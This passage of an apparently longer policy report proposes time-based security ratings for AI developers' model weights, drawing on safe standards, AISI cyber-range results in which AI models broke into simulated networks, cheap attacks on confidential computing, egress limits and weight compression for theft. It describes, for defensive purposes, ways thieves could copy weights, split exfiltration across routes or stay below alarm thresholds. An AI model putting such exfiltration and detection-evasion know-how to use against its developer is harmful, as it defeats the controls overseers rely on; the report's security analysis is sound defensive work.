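| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 version | Through RAND's levels | RAND's classes, depending on what the model can do |
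| SL5 standard, 2026 | 43 controls | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

None of these documents requires developers to measure attacker effort. Some call for outside reviews or simulated attacks, but developers don't have to report how many people attacked, for how long, with what equipment and how far they got. The better documents describe the attacker and his tools, but nobody has measured how long he would need, as testers do for safes.

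According to IDM's news report *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 of January 2026 sets baseline requirements for AI security through 13 principles, from secure design onwards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on cybersecurity under the AI Act, went out for comment in May 2026. It is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security objective, and these could in principle include a test of attacker effort.

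### A $50 attack on a listed control

One measure in the EU code, *confidential computing*, shows why a list of controls should specify the attackers those controls are meant to stop. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. The processor can also send a customer a signed statement that the program is running in this protected mode. This should let a developer run a model on a cloud company's servers without the company being able to read the weights.

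In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three ways to defeat this protection with cheap equipment connected to a server's memory.

| Study | Equipment cost | Protection defeated | Memory type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 |

TEE.fail matters most for new AI servers because it attacks DDR5, the newer type of memory. TEE.fail also showed that the extracted keys could undermine the signed statements behind Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips. A customer could then believe that a model was running in protected mode when it wasn't.

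All three attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote hacker can't use them alone. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical controls could reduce the risk.

The replies are partly reasonable. A TL-30 safe isn't defective just because a torch can open it, and the Common Criteria method also lets an evaluator disregard tampering if the owner restricts physical access to the product. But the protection then depends on the data centre's doors, guards and staff checks. A developer that uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the cloud company's technicians gets much less protection than it may expect, since those technicians can have the access these attacks require.

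The low prices can also make such an attack look easier than it is. By price alone, all this equipment would count as standard in ENISA's table and fit the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur. That amateur would lack the skill to develop the attack and has no way into the building. An insider working with a capable group has the access and may have the skill, and RAND's OC3 category covers both insiders and such groups.

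## Which assumptions behind a time rating fail for an AI developer's systems?

A safe is a good model for the locked room around a server but a poorer one for the software running on it, because safe ratings depend on facts about steel and burglars that often don't hold when someone steals model weights over a network. A test can allow for most of these differences, but it is harder to allow for AI, which has become so good at breaking into networks that a rating may be out of date within months.

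### Using the same flaw twice

A burglar who has drilled open one safe still has to drill the next one, but someone who finds a flaw in software can write a program that exploits it and use that program against every company that runs the same software. Safe locks that contain software have the same problem, as the Securam research showed.

Suppose testers need 400 hours to find a flaw in a developer's remote-access software and two hours to break in with it. On the day of the test, the developer could claim that a theft takes 402 hours. If someone else publishes the flaw a month later, the figure drops to two hours, although the developer has changed nothing. Separate scores for finding and repeating an attack, which the smart-card method uses, would show this risk in advance but wouldn't remove it.

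Software has a large advantage over steel because its maker can repair every copy, while the owner of a safe with a weak door has to replace it or live with the weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports the results of a competition that ended in August 2025, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The finalists' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in software by the organisers and patched 43 of them, at $152 per fix.

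The benefit of patching depends on how quickly the developer does it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. In the example, the two-hour attack works for only six hours after publication if the developer patches by then, and for two weeks if it waits that long. Patching doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that this OpenAI model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software.

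### Testing a network in use

UL's testers can wreck a safe because the factory makes thousands like it. An AI developer has only one network, which its staff are using, so testers can't risk destroying a training run or leaking the weights they are supposed to help protect.

Testers could instead attack a replica of the developer's systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). It is still much smaller than most companies' networks.

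Testing a replica also measures only the quality of the design, but attackers often get in through mistakes that aren't in the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Zero Energy had a misconfigured router that AISI's review missed. A replica of a developer's network built from its documentation would leave out errors like this.

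Testing the real network, within limits, is therefore better. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using AI models to look for errors in the institute's own cloud environment. A developer could go further by storing a dummy file of the same size as the weights, with the same protection, and asking testers to copy it. A careful test leaves the network intact, so the testers don't need a second sample. But they would have to avoid methods that might bring systems down, so a thief who used those methods could finish sooner.

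Some parts of the network, such as chips that store encryption keys, come in thousands of identical copies, so a type test works for them.

### How long a result stays valid

A safe changes little between the laboratory test and its installation in a shop, or over its first few years of use. An AI developer's systems keep changing, because the developer installs new software every week, hires people and gives them accounts. An engineer who opens a temporary connection can invalidate a test result from the day before.

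Frequent retesting would help, and AI makes it much cheaper. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, typically broke into Zero Energy for $168. One such run a week would cost less than $9,000 a year. Testing a real developer's network would cost more, because the network is larger and people would have to supervise the attack, but a company that trains leading models could afford even a hundred times that sum. An automated attack wouldn't find every weakness. In particular, it wouldn't show whether a stranger could talk an employee into handing over a password.

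The rating needs an expiry date between tests, and it should come much sooner than UL's seven-year review. In December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date.

### No noise and no empty safe

A burglar has to stay beside the safe, often making a lot of noise, and the police may arrest him there. If he sets off the alarm on his first attempt, he is less likely to try again. A remote attacker can work from a country that won't extradite him and try again after each failure, so even an unreliable attack is dangerous. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

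But attacks on a network can be noisy too, in that they set off alerts. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that attacks by the newest AI models would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. This is the principle of timely detection again. A test could penalise each alert, much as EN 1143-1 gives a safe more points for resisting a loud tool. AISI's results so far can't be used to set that penalty, because no defenders responded to alerts in either of the tests described below.

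Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so a developer won't find them missing the way a shop finds cash missing after a theft. This makes it harder for the whole industry to learn, because a developer that knows of no theft can't tell whether its defences worked or whether it failed to detect one.

The US government already deals with this problem by rating its cabinets separately for surreptitious entry. A developer's test could similarly record whether and when the security staff noticed the attack. If the testers copy the dummy file in three days and nobody notices for a month, a guard force that can respond in ten minutes will be too late to stop them. The staff have a reasonable chance of noticing, since weights are very large files and copying them creates a lot of traffic.

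Stolen weights also lose some of their value over time. AISI found in its cyber tests that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, trailed the best models by four to seven months. If that gap persists, a barrier that delays a thief for a year might protect most of the value the thief would get from a model's cyber abilities. The thief could still use the weights in other ways, such as to study how to get around the model's safeguards.

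### What a tool list leaves out

A committee can list most of the ways to get through a steel door, but EN 1143-1 had no gas test for cash-machine safes until criminals were already blowing them up. Listing the attacks is far harder for software, because attackers can write new tools as they go. In AISI's test on Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security.

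Experts may not foresee the attack that works. According to a second-hand account in Diario TI, the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the target. If that is right, a list of tools written by the same reviewers could well have left out something the models used.

Attacks that use insiders or deception fit a tool list even less well. A deceptive phone call to an employee may succeed in ten minutes or never, depending on who answers. Bribing an engineer takes no technical effort, so a rating in hours would be meaningless.

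A standard can avoid part of this problem by specifying where the attackers start instead of which tools they carry. The error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", in a statement Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version will have one starting position outside the network and one inside.

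A developer could give its testers an engineer's laptop and password and measure how long an attack takes from there. The result wouldn't show how hard it is to get the laptop, but it also wouldn't depend on a guess about that. UL similarly lets its staff study the inside of a cash machine before they attack it.

### AI as a new tool

When a better drill or saw appears, standards for safes add it to the tool list. AI is harder to add because it replaces the attacker's skill and working hours, which most ratings take as given. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, without changing their goals much.

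AISI has measured some of this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

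AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what AI can do, so a test that names only the model may not specify the attacker precisely enough.

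These results don't show that AI can break into an AI developer's systems. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders. The model began with access to the network and wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The 20 hours are also an estimate, not the time of an actual attack. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of anonymous online notes, gives about 14 hours for what seems to be the same range. AISI plotted the models' progress against *tokens* rather than time. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so nobody can work out from AISI's results how many hours a 20-hour barrier would last against Mythos Preview.

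Zero Energy is a much harder test. The simulated company has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on its machines. AISI didn't plant a way in. The attacker has to recover a scrambled copy (a *hash*) of the administrator's password for the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed.

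| Model | Runs solved | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Safe standards would use that run for the rating.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models solved it the first time AISI used the range. The people who built the barrier badly overestimated how long it would last, much like manufacturers whose doors fail BRE's tests.

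This test also has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. An important Windows protection was also off, the software lacked recent patches, and nobody was watching for intruders. The router error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. However, Zero Energy had none of the old and forgotten systems that often make an attacker's work easier at real companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

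AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The models could do more with more money or human help, but a live security team could stop attacks that succeeded in the test. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and the model solved none in the top category.

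### Hours, dollars, tokens or days

A rating in human hours would be easy to understand, but it would not hold for attackers who use AI. An attacker with a capable model can run many copies at once without hiring anyone. The rating would still describe how hard the work is for people, but it would no longer be a minimum for the time or money an attacker needs.

Human hours are also hard to measure for long attacks. AISI estimates the difficulty of a separate set of shorter cyber tasks in expert hours, but it timed experts on only a little over a third of them and has few timings for the six longest. Those tasks take at most 12 hours, so a developer that wants protection against months of work would have to rely even more on estimates.

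The pace of change is also a problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks five times as long as they can today in about 11 months. AISI warns that its trend isn't a prediction, but newer models had exceeded it by May.

Money has the advantage of combining people, equipment and computing in one figure, but the typical cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The change before that was even more abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so nobody could have put a price on success with it, and then a new model could do it for $429.

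The price also leaves out the cost of getting a model without safeguards. A state might have its own, but a criminal may have to wait for an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A rating in dollars would therefore fall sharply for some attackers on the day someone publishes such a model.

The amount of computing an attack needs is no more stable, because a better model uses computing more efficiently. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 73 million tokens for Zero Energy. In April, Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten attempts at the easier range, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Token counts therefore help compare two runs of one model, but they are a poor guide to the effort an attacker with another model would need.

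Calendar time fell about as fast as cost, from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Time is still the best unit for the result, because a developer can compare it with the time its own staff need to respond. Money, tokens, people and starting access belong in the description of the attacker, as the tool kit does in LPS 1175. A result might then be that a named model, with $10,000 to spend and an employee's password, failed to copy the dummy file in 14 days. If a much better model comes out, everyone can see that the result is old. They can't recalculate it, as they can when a committee changes the points for a building hammer, because the new model may find a different way in.

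A rating in calendar time is most likely to stay valid where the delay doesn't depend on solving a problem. If a network physically can't send data faster than a certain rate, a more skilled attacker still has to wait just as long to extract the same amount of data. A limit that exists only in software gives less assurance, since an attacker who gains control of the system may be able to switch it off.

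### Doors, cages and cabinets

AI doesn't help anyone cut through steel much faster, so the existing ratings can apply directly to the doors, walls, cages and cabinets around a developer's servers. These barriers matter because some attacks, such as the cheap ones on confidential computing, require physical access to the machine. As with a vault, the developer still has to check the weakest side and install an alarm that detects an attack early.

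The developer needs to choose the right size of opening, because a thief can pull a storage drive through a hole much too small for a person. In an LPS 1175 test of a server cabinet, the laboratory could use a drive as the test object. The US government's test for covert entry is a better model for an attacker who only wants to connect a small device and leave it there. Even a narrow gap could matter in that test.

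Ratings for electronic locks call for more caution than ratings for the doors they are fitted to, because AI may help attackers find flaws in the locks' software. A developer would be unwise to assume that a lock's rating from 2024 is still as reliable as the door's.

Other parts of the developer's security need different measures:

| What the developer protects | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Doors, cages and server cabinets | Existing time ratings, with a suitable size of hole |
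| Chips that store keys | Points for attack effort, from tests on expendable samples |
| Networks and software | Days that a named attacker fails to copy a dummy file, with an expiry date |
| Access by staff | Number of people who would have to cooperate in a theft |

For theft by staff, the number of people needed to copy the weights is a more informative measure than the time it would take. If one administrator can copy them alone, a stronger server cage won't stop him, because he already has access. If copying them takes two people from different teams, a thief has to recruit or deceive both, and either might report him.

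## What could a time-rated requirement for an AI developer say?

People have suggested rating computers like safes since at least 1999, but nobody seems to have proposed such a rating for AI developers. *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (Tan, 1999) proposed a laboratory that would test every version of a security product and rate it by time and tools, as UL rates a safe. Vendors could then claim that a product resists certain tools for a certain time, but not that it is simply secure. Tan also wanted something like UL's listing and spot-checks of alarm installers, because a good product can fail if it is installed badly.

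Tan argued that nobody misses a copied file, so a hacker has unlimited time unless someone detects him, and a rating in minutes means little until detection improves. Tan therefore thought GSA's cabinets were a better model than commercial safes for protecting sensitive information. Tan also saw a problem with demand, because insurers push shops to buy rated safes, but companies that had been hacked preferred to absorb the loss quietly, so no insurer was pushing them to buy rated software.

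In 2000 or so, a new organisation called the Center for Internet Security planned to rate network products from 1 to 10. Schneier (2001), in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?*, a column for Communications of the ACM, called this "not a good idea, not now, and possibly not ever". He had five objections:

- New attacks appear so often that a rating would be obsolete within months or weeks.
- Testing a reasonably sized program would cost millions of dollars and still be incomplete.
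- Attacks on computers don't take time the way safecracking does, because once someone publishes a flaw, repeating the attack takes almost no effort.
- Components that are secure alone can fail when they work together.
- Most firewalls fail because of how people configure them, and no product rating covers an employee who resets a password for a stranger on the phone.

The last two objections apply mainly to ratings for products. If testers attack the network that a developer has installed, they also test how its parts work together and how people have configured them. The objection about new attacks is harder to answer. An expiry date helps, but a rating can still become wrong before it expires. Schneier himself expected that insurers would eventually make some form of independent testing inevitable.

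Others proposed measuring effort without minutes or tool lists. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) argued that the cost of breaking into a system is an effective metric, and one that manufacturers can measure from the first tests until they retire the product. A Bellevue University (2014) blog post recommended UL's approach for cybersecurity and cited a 2001 report by Schudel and Wood, who argued that an adversary's work factor can be measured.

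The SL5 standard is the closest thing to a time-rated requirement for AI developers. In it, Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker by people, years and budget, as RAND does, and require solid walls, a response time for alarms, and a physical limit on outgoing data. A developer that followed all this still wouldn't know how long a theft would take. The requirement below is an illustration of how a standard could address that, assembled from existing standards and using example numbers.

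### Eight fields

| Field | What to specify | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and boundary | Which files count as weights, where every copy is, and every side of the barrier | UL 687's list of faces; the Defense Department's weakest-element rule |
| Attacker | Number of people, skill, tools, money, inside knowledge and starting access | LPS 1175 for people and tools; Common Criteria for skill and knowledge; AISI's cyber ranges for starting access |
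| Success | How much the attacker must copy, and who would notice | EN 1143-1 for the size of the hole; GSA for forced, covert and surreptitious entry |
| Minimum effort | How long the attacker must fail | LPS 1175 |
| Detection and response | Longest time to an alarm, and from the alarm to the end of the attack | US rules for storing classified documents |
| Tester | Who attacks, who chooses them and what they may see beforehand | ECB's test guide; GSA |
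| Exclusions | Attacks that the test leaves out | EN 1630 |
| End of the rating | An expiry date, and events that end it sooner | UL's reviews; GSA's rules on lost approval |

The requirement needs to define the asset carefully because developers have no existing definition to adopt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists gaps in current data centre standards, including the lack of a definition of weights and *checkpoints* (copies saved during training) as critical data. There is also no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights. A rule that covers only the finished model would leave recent checkpoints unprotected, and these may be almost as good.

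Copies of the weights outside the developer's own buildings matter just as much. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, argues that Anthropic's weights are in many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If so, a test at one site shows little about the company's overall security. The weakest-element rule would give the developer the rating of its worst-protected copy.

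Insiders are easiest to classify by their access, because a tester can check someone's access far more easily than their skill. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and classes all other insiders as "basic". The word "sophisticated" is misleading, since a careless engineer with access qualifies.

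With small changes, GSA's three kinds of entry can also describe theft by copying files. A forced theft sets off an alarm during the attack. A covert theft leaves traces that a later review of the logs would find, and a surreptitious theft leaves none. A regulator could reasonably require developers to resist surreptitious theft for longer than the other two kinds, as GSA does.

Minimum effort should be measured by the fastest successful attempt, as it is for safes. *Analogy to safes, TL-15, TL-60, F-30*, a page of talk notes on Adam Shostack's website, applies safe ratings to software and stresses that variance matters as well as the average.

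### A locked server cage

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on servers in a locked cage inside a data centre. It expects two intruders with battery-powered saws and grinders, which corresponds to tool kit F in LPS 1175.

The requirement could start with a response time. Thiergart and colleagues take theirs from the rules for US intelligence facilities, which allow five minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for GSA-approved containers. A running server can't be locked in such a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies.

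A cage rated F5 would hold only for as long as the guards may take to arrive, while one rated F10 would leave a margin of five minutes. Since BRE Global doubts that there will be many F10 products, the developer buys two F5 doors, one for the room and one for the cage. Both doors count toward the delay only if the alarm goes off when the attack on the room door begins.

The developer then checks the rest of the cage.

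| Part of the cage | What the developer finds | Minutes shown against kit F | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, fully locked | F5 | 5 | None needed |
| Door, pulled shut | A1 | 0 | Bolts that engage automatically, tested in that state |
| Walls | Wire mesh rated C5 | 0 | Panels rated F5 |
| Floor | Raised tiles, with the mesh ending at the tiles | 0 | Extend the barrier down to the concrete |
| Top | Open to the space above the ceiling | 0 | A roof rated F5 |

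The mesh might hold for two or three minutes against kit F, but nobody has tested it, so the developer can't count on that time. The gap under the floor is worse, because an intruder could lift a tile outside the cage, crawl under the mesh and come up beside the servers without cutting anything.

The SL5 standard rules out such a gap by requiring the walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier. Openings for air, power and fire suppression must not weaken it. The developer should also ask the laboratory to use a storage drive as the test object, since the usual LPS 1175 ellipse is far larger than a drive.

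The lock needs its own check, because testing the door for an F5 rating wouldn't reveal a flaw like those in the Securam safe locks. An alarm that sounds whenever the door opens outside approved hours would at least alert the guards, but the door would no longer delay the intruder. To guard against people with valid passes, the SL5 standard instead requires two authorised people to be present at all times.

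### An egress limit

An *egress limit* is a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network. It provides delay in much the same way as a wall does, and the arithmetic is simpler:

delay = size of the weights in bits ÷ speed limit in bits per second

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 megabit a second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The last column shows the delay if the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

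| Limit per second | 1 terabyte | The same, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 10 megabits | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 gigabits | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why a limit on outgoing data is attractive. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever flaw they used. The limit therefore works even against attacks nobody has foreseen, provided it covers every way out.

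Anthropic has published more than any other developer about using an egress limit, though it has not published a speed. In May 2025 it reported "preliminary" egress controls, which it described as more experimental than its other new measures. It said that setting them up had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which also improved detection. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even someone who had already broken in would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

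Anthropic has since looked at cutting some systems off from outside networks. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built a prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't focused on giving the prototype physical security to match, but it added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres.

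Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data transfer speed around each *weight enclave*, the part of the network that can read the weights directly. Their overview of the standard gives no figure for that speed either. Data that would exceed the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, and they concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

#### How low can the limit go?

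The limit has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 1 megabit a second is enough for 360,000 users. A service with 100 million users needs about 278 megabits a second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in eight hours. One picture a day per user would multiply the traffic by about 50.

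A developer can reduce the traffic without turning customers away. Text compresses much better than weights, so the same answers fit under a tighter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests putting the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model writes the full text for the customer and sends the stronger one only questions that can be answered in a few bits. The stronger model's enclave then needs very little outgoing capacity, although customers may get worse answers than they would from the stronger model directly.

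#### What shortens the delay

Compression undermines the calculation most. Brown and colleagues report shrinking a small 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16, though going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a factor of nearly 14. After some retraining, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 61.2% when they compressed it about seven times, though they retrained it on a twentieth as much text. Their claims of 100 times or more rest on how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals, and they didn't run full evaluations on the largest model. A factor of 16 is a sensible planning figure for now, and a regulator should expect to raise it.

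A thief can also use several routes at once. If a hundred sites each hold a copy of the weights and may send 1 megabit a second, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different part from each and finish in 22 hours instead of 93 days. Limits per customer have the same weakness, because a thief can open many accounts and hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The rule therefore has to cap the combined total across all sites and accounts.

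A thief who loses his connection after copying a third of a file keeps that third and may come back for the rest, whereas an interrupted burglar usually doesn't return. The delay calculation should therefore include all the data that has left since the weights were last changed. Brown and colleagues tested a defence in which the developer keeps transforming the weights, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. They found an easy way around it for a single layer, but reassembling a whole model was much harder.

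The calculation doesn't apply if someone bypasses the egress limit. An attacker who breaks in may be able to disable a limit set in software, and an employee can carry out a terabyte on a disk in his pocket. Data can also leave on the encrypted disks that the SL5 standard allows, so someone has to count and track them. Nor does an egress limit stop research ideas from leaking, which RAND points out can happen through a conversation or a visible screen.

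#### Who notices in time?

Long delays help because they give staff more chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. If p is 1%, the thief has a 39% chance over 93 days, but a 94% chance over the 5.8 days that a compressed copy takes. They keep p constant for simplicity and acknowledge that a busier attacker might be easier to detect.

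Even a slow response after detection can prevent the theft of a model's weights if data can only leave slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one incident, in which nobody took weights, within 90 minutes of learning of it. In 90 minutes at 1 megabit a second, a thief could take 675 megabytes, about 1% of the one-terabyte file after compression. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief could take the uncompressed file six times. The 90 minutes don't include the time before Anthropic learned of the incident, so a developer also needs to know how long an attack can run before it is detected.

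### A weak and a strong version

A weak requirement might read:

> The developer must use egress controls and keep its model weights highly protected against most attackers.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard contains almost the same phrase about "most attackers". Most people who attack a large company are amateurs, so a developer could satisfy this wording and still be easy for a competent criminal group to breach. Anthropic's policy was better than the phrase suggests because it also listed which groups it meant. But the list was still open to dispute, because it excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and the critical post argues that many more organisations have such abilities.

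A strong version of the same requirement would give numbers:

> Four experienced testers from a laboratory that the regulator picks must try for 14 days to copy 62.5 gigabytes of a one-terabyte dummy file out of the weight enclave, and fail. They get the network drawings, an engineer's laptop and password, $10,000 for computing, and the strongest AI model on public sale. Hardware must limit the enclave's total outgoing traffic, over all routes, to 400 kilobits a second. The security team, which doesn't know the date of the test, must notice any copying within three days and stop it within 90 minutes of noticing. The test doesn't cover people with approved access to the weights, theft of hardware, or leaks of research ideas. The result expires after 90 days, or at once if the developer puts a copy of the weights outside the enclave, changes the traffic limit, or learns of a way in that the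 testers missed, or if a clearly stronger AI model goes on sale.

The 62.5 gigabytes, a sixteenth of a terabyte, are the size of the compressed weights. The dummy file should consist of random data so that the testers can't compress it. At 400 kilobits a second, 62.5 gigabytes take about 14½ days to send, so the testers have to find a way round the limit, such as a forgotten maintenance connection. If the security team takes the full three days to notice, about 13 gigabytes will have left, roughly a fifth of what a thief needs.

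The drawback of this version is its slow connection. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 400 kilobits a second can carry enough text for about 144,000 users. That suits a research network or a model placed behind a weaker one, but not a large public service. To accommodate a large public service, the regulator would have to accept a shorter delay and require much faster detection.

The strong version could also turn out to be wrong. If thieves learn to compress weights 50 times, 62.5 gigabytes is too high a limit, and a developer could pass the test and still lose its model in under five days. The weak version avoids this problem only because it doesn't commit the developer to anything a tester could check.

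### What would it cost?

At $2,000 a day per tester, four testers working ten days each would cost $80,000, and a test every 90 days would cost about $320,000 a year. A leading developer can easily afford that. A small firm might not be able to, but a regulator could limit the rule to models whose theft would be dangerous. Schneier's estimate of millions of dollars per product dates from when people did all the testing. Anthropic reports that its automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on its bioweapon filters, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and getting past a filter is a different task from breaking into a network, but the result suggests that part of the testing will get cheaper.

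The larger drawback is probably lost work. Researchers would wait longer for data, and some kinds of training might have to move to a single site. Anthropic measured the lost work in its prototype but published no figure in the roadmap. A regulator should want a figure before setting a limit, because a speed limit too low for ordinary work will lead staff to create exceptions, and data could be stolen through each one.

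### Tests built to the rule

A developer will prepare for whatever the test measures. It might watch the dummy file more closely than the real weights, or put its best people on duty during the week of the test. Surprise dates and a dummy file stored among the real ones make this harder. But a security team that believes an attack is real may shut down a training run or call the police, so a few senior people would have to know about the test and be ready to step in.

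If every laboratory gives its testers the same budget and starting access, customers can compare developers, but developers can prepare for exactly that attack. Letting testers choose a different starting point each time finds more weaknesses but makes results harder to compare. For model weights, finding weaknesses seems more important, since few people need to rank developers and a single missed route can be enough for a theft. One compromise would be a standard test for the rating followed by occasional unannounced checks, like UL's spot checks of alarm installers, which Tan wanted to copy.

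The result may also depend on who chooses the testing laboratory. A developer that hires its own testers can pick lenient ones, as a safe maker could, and Schneier warned of bodies that make money by selling seals of approval. Letting a regulator choose avoids this but gives outsiders a detailed view of the company's defences, which is a risk. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support independent evaluators inside AI companies, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

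### How much of the result to publish

Customers, governments and other developers have an interest in knowing how well a company protects its weights, and unless it publishes results, they have to take its word for it. But a full report would also help thieves. Partly for this reason, Anthropic removes some passages from its public roadmap and shares the complete version with its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. So many people can read the complete version that a thief may be able to get it by recruiting one of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on redactions and external review.

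The regulator could receive all the details of a rating, while the public sees only the description of the attacker, the number of days, the date and the exclusions. This would give a thief little useful information. The exclusions are the most sensitive part because they point to attacks that nobody tested, but without them a buyer will overestimate what the rating covers.

Whether to publish the speed limit is less clear-cut. Publishing it lets a thief calculate how long he needs, but a limit built into hardware delays him just as long even if he knows it, and publication lets outsiders check the developer's arithmetic. The level of traffic that sets off an alarm should stay secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

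Failed tests are the hardest case. Announcing a failure at once would invite attacks before the developer has fixed the flaw, so a delay of perhaps 30 days makes sense, even though customers would be relying on an outdated rating in the meantime. Keeping failures secret permanently would let a developer repeat the test until one team happened to miss the flaw. If each team has an 80% chance of finding it, a developer that changes nothing still has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The public record should therefore list every attempt, including the failures.
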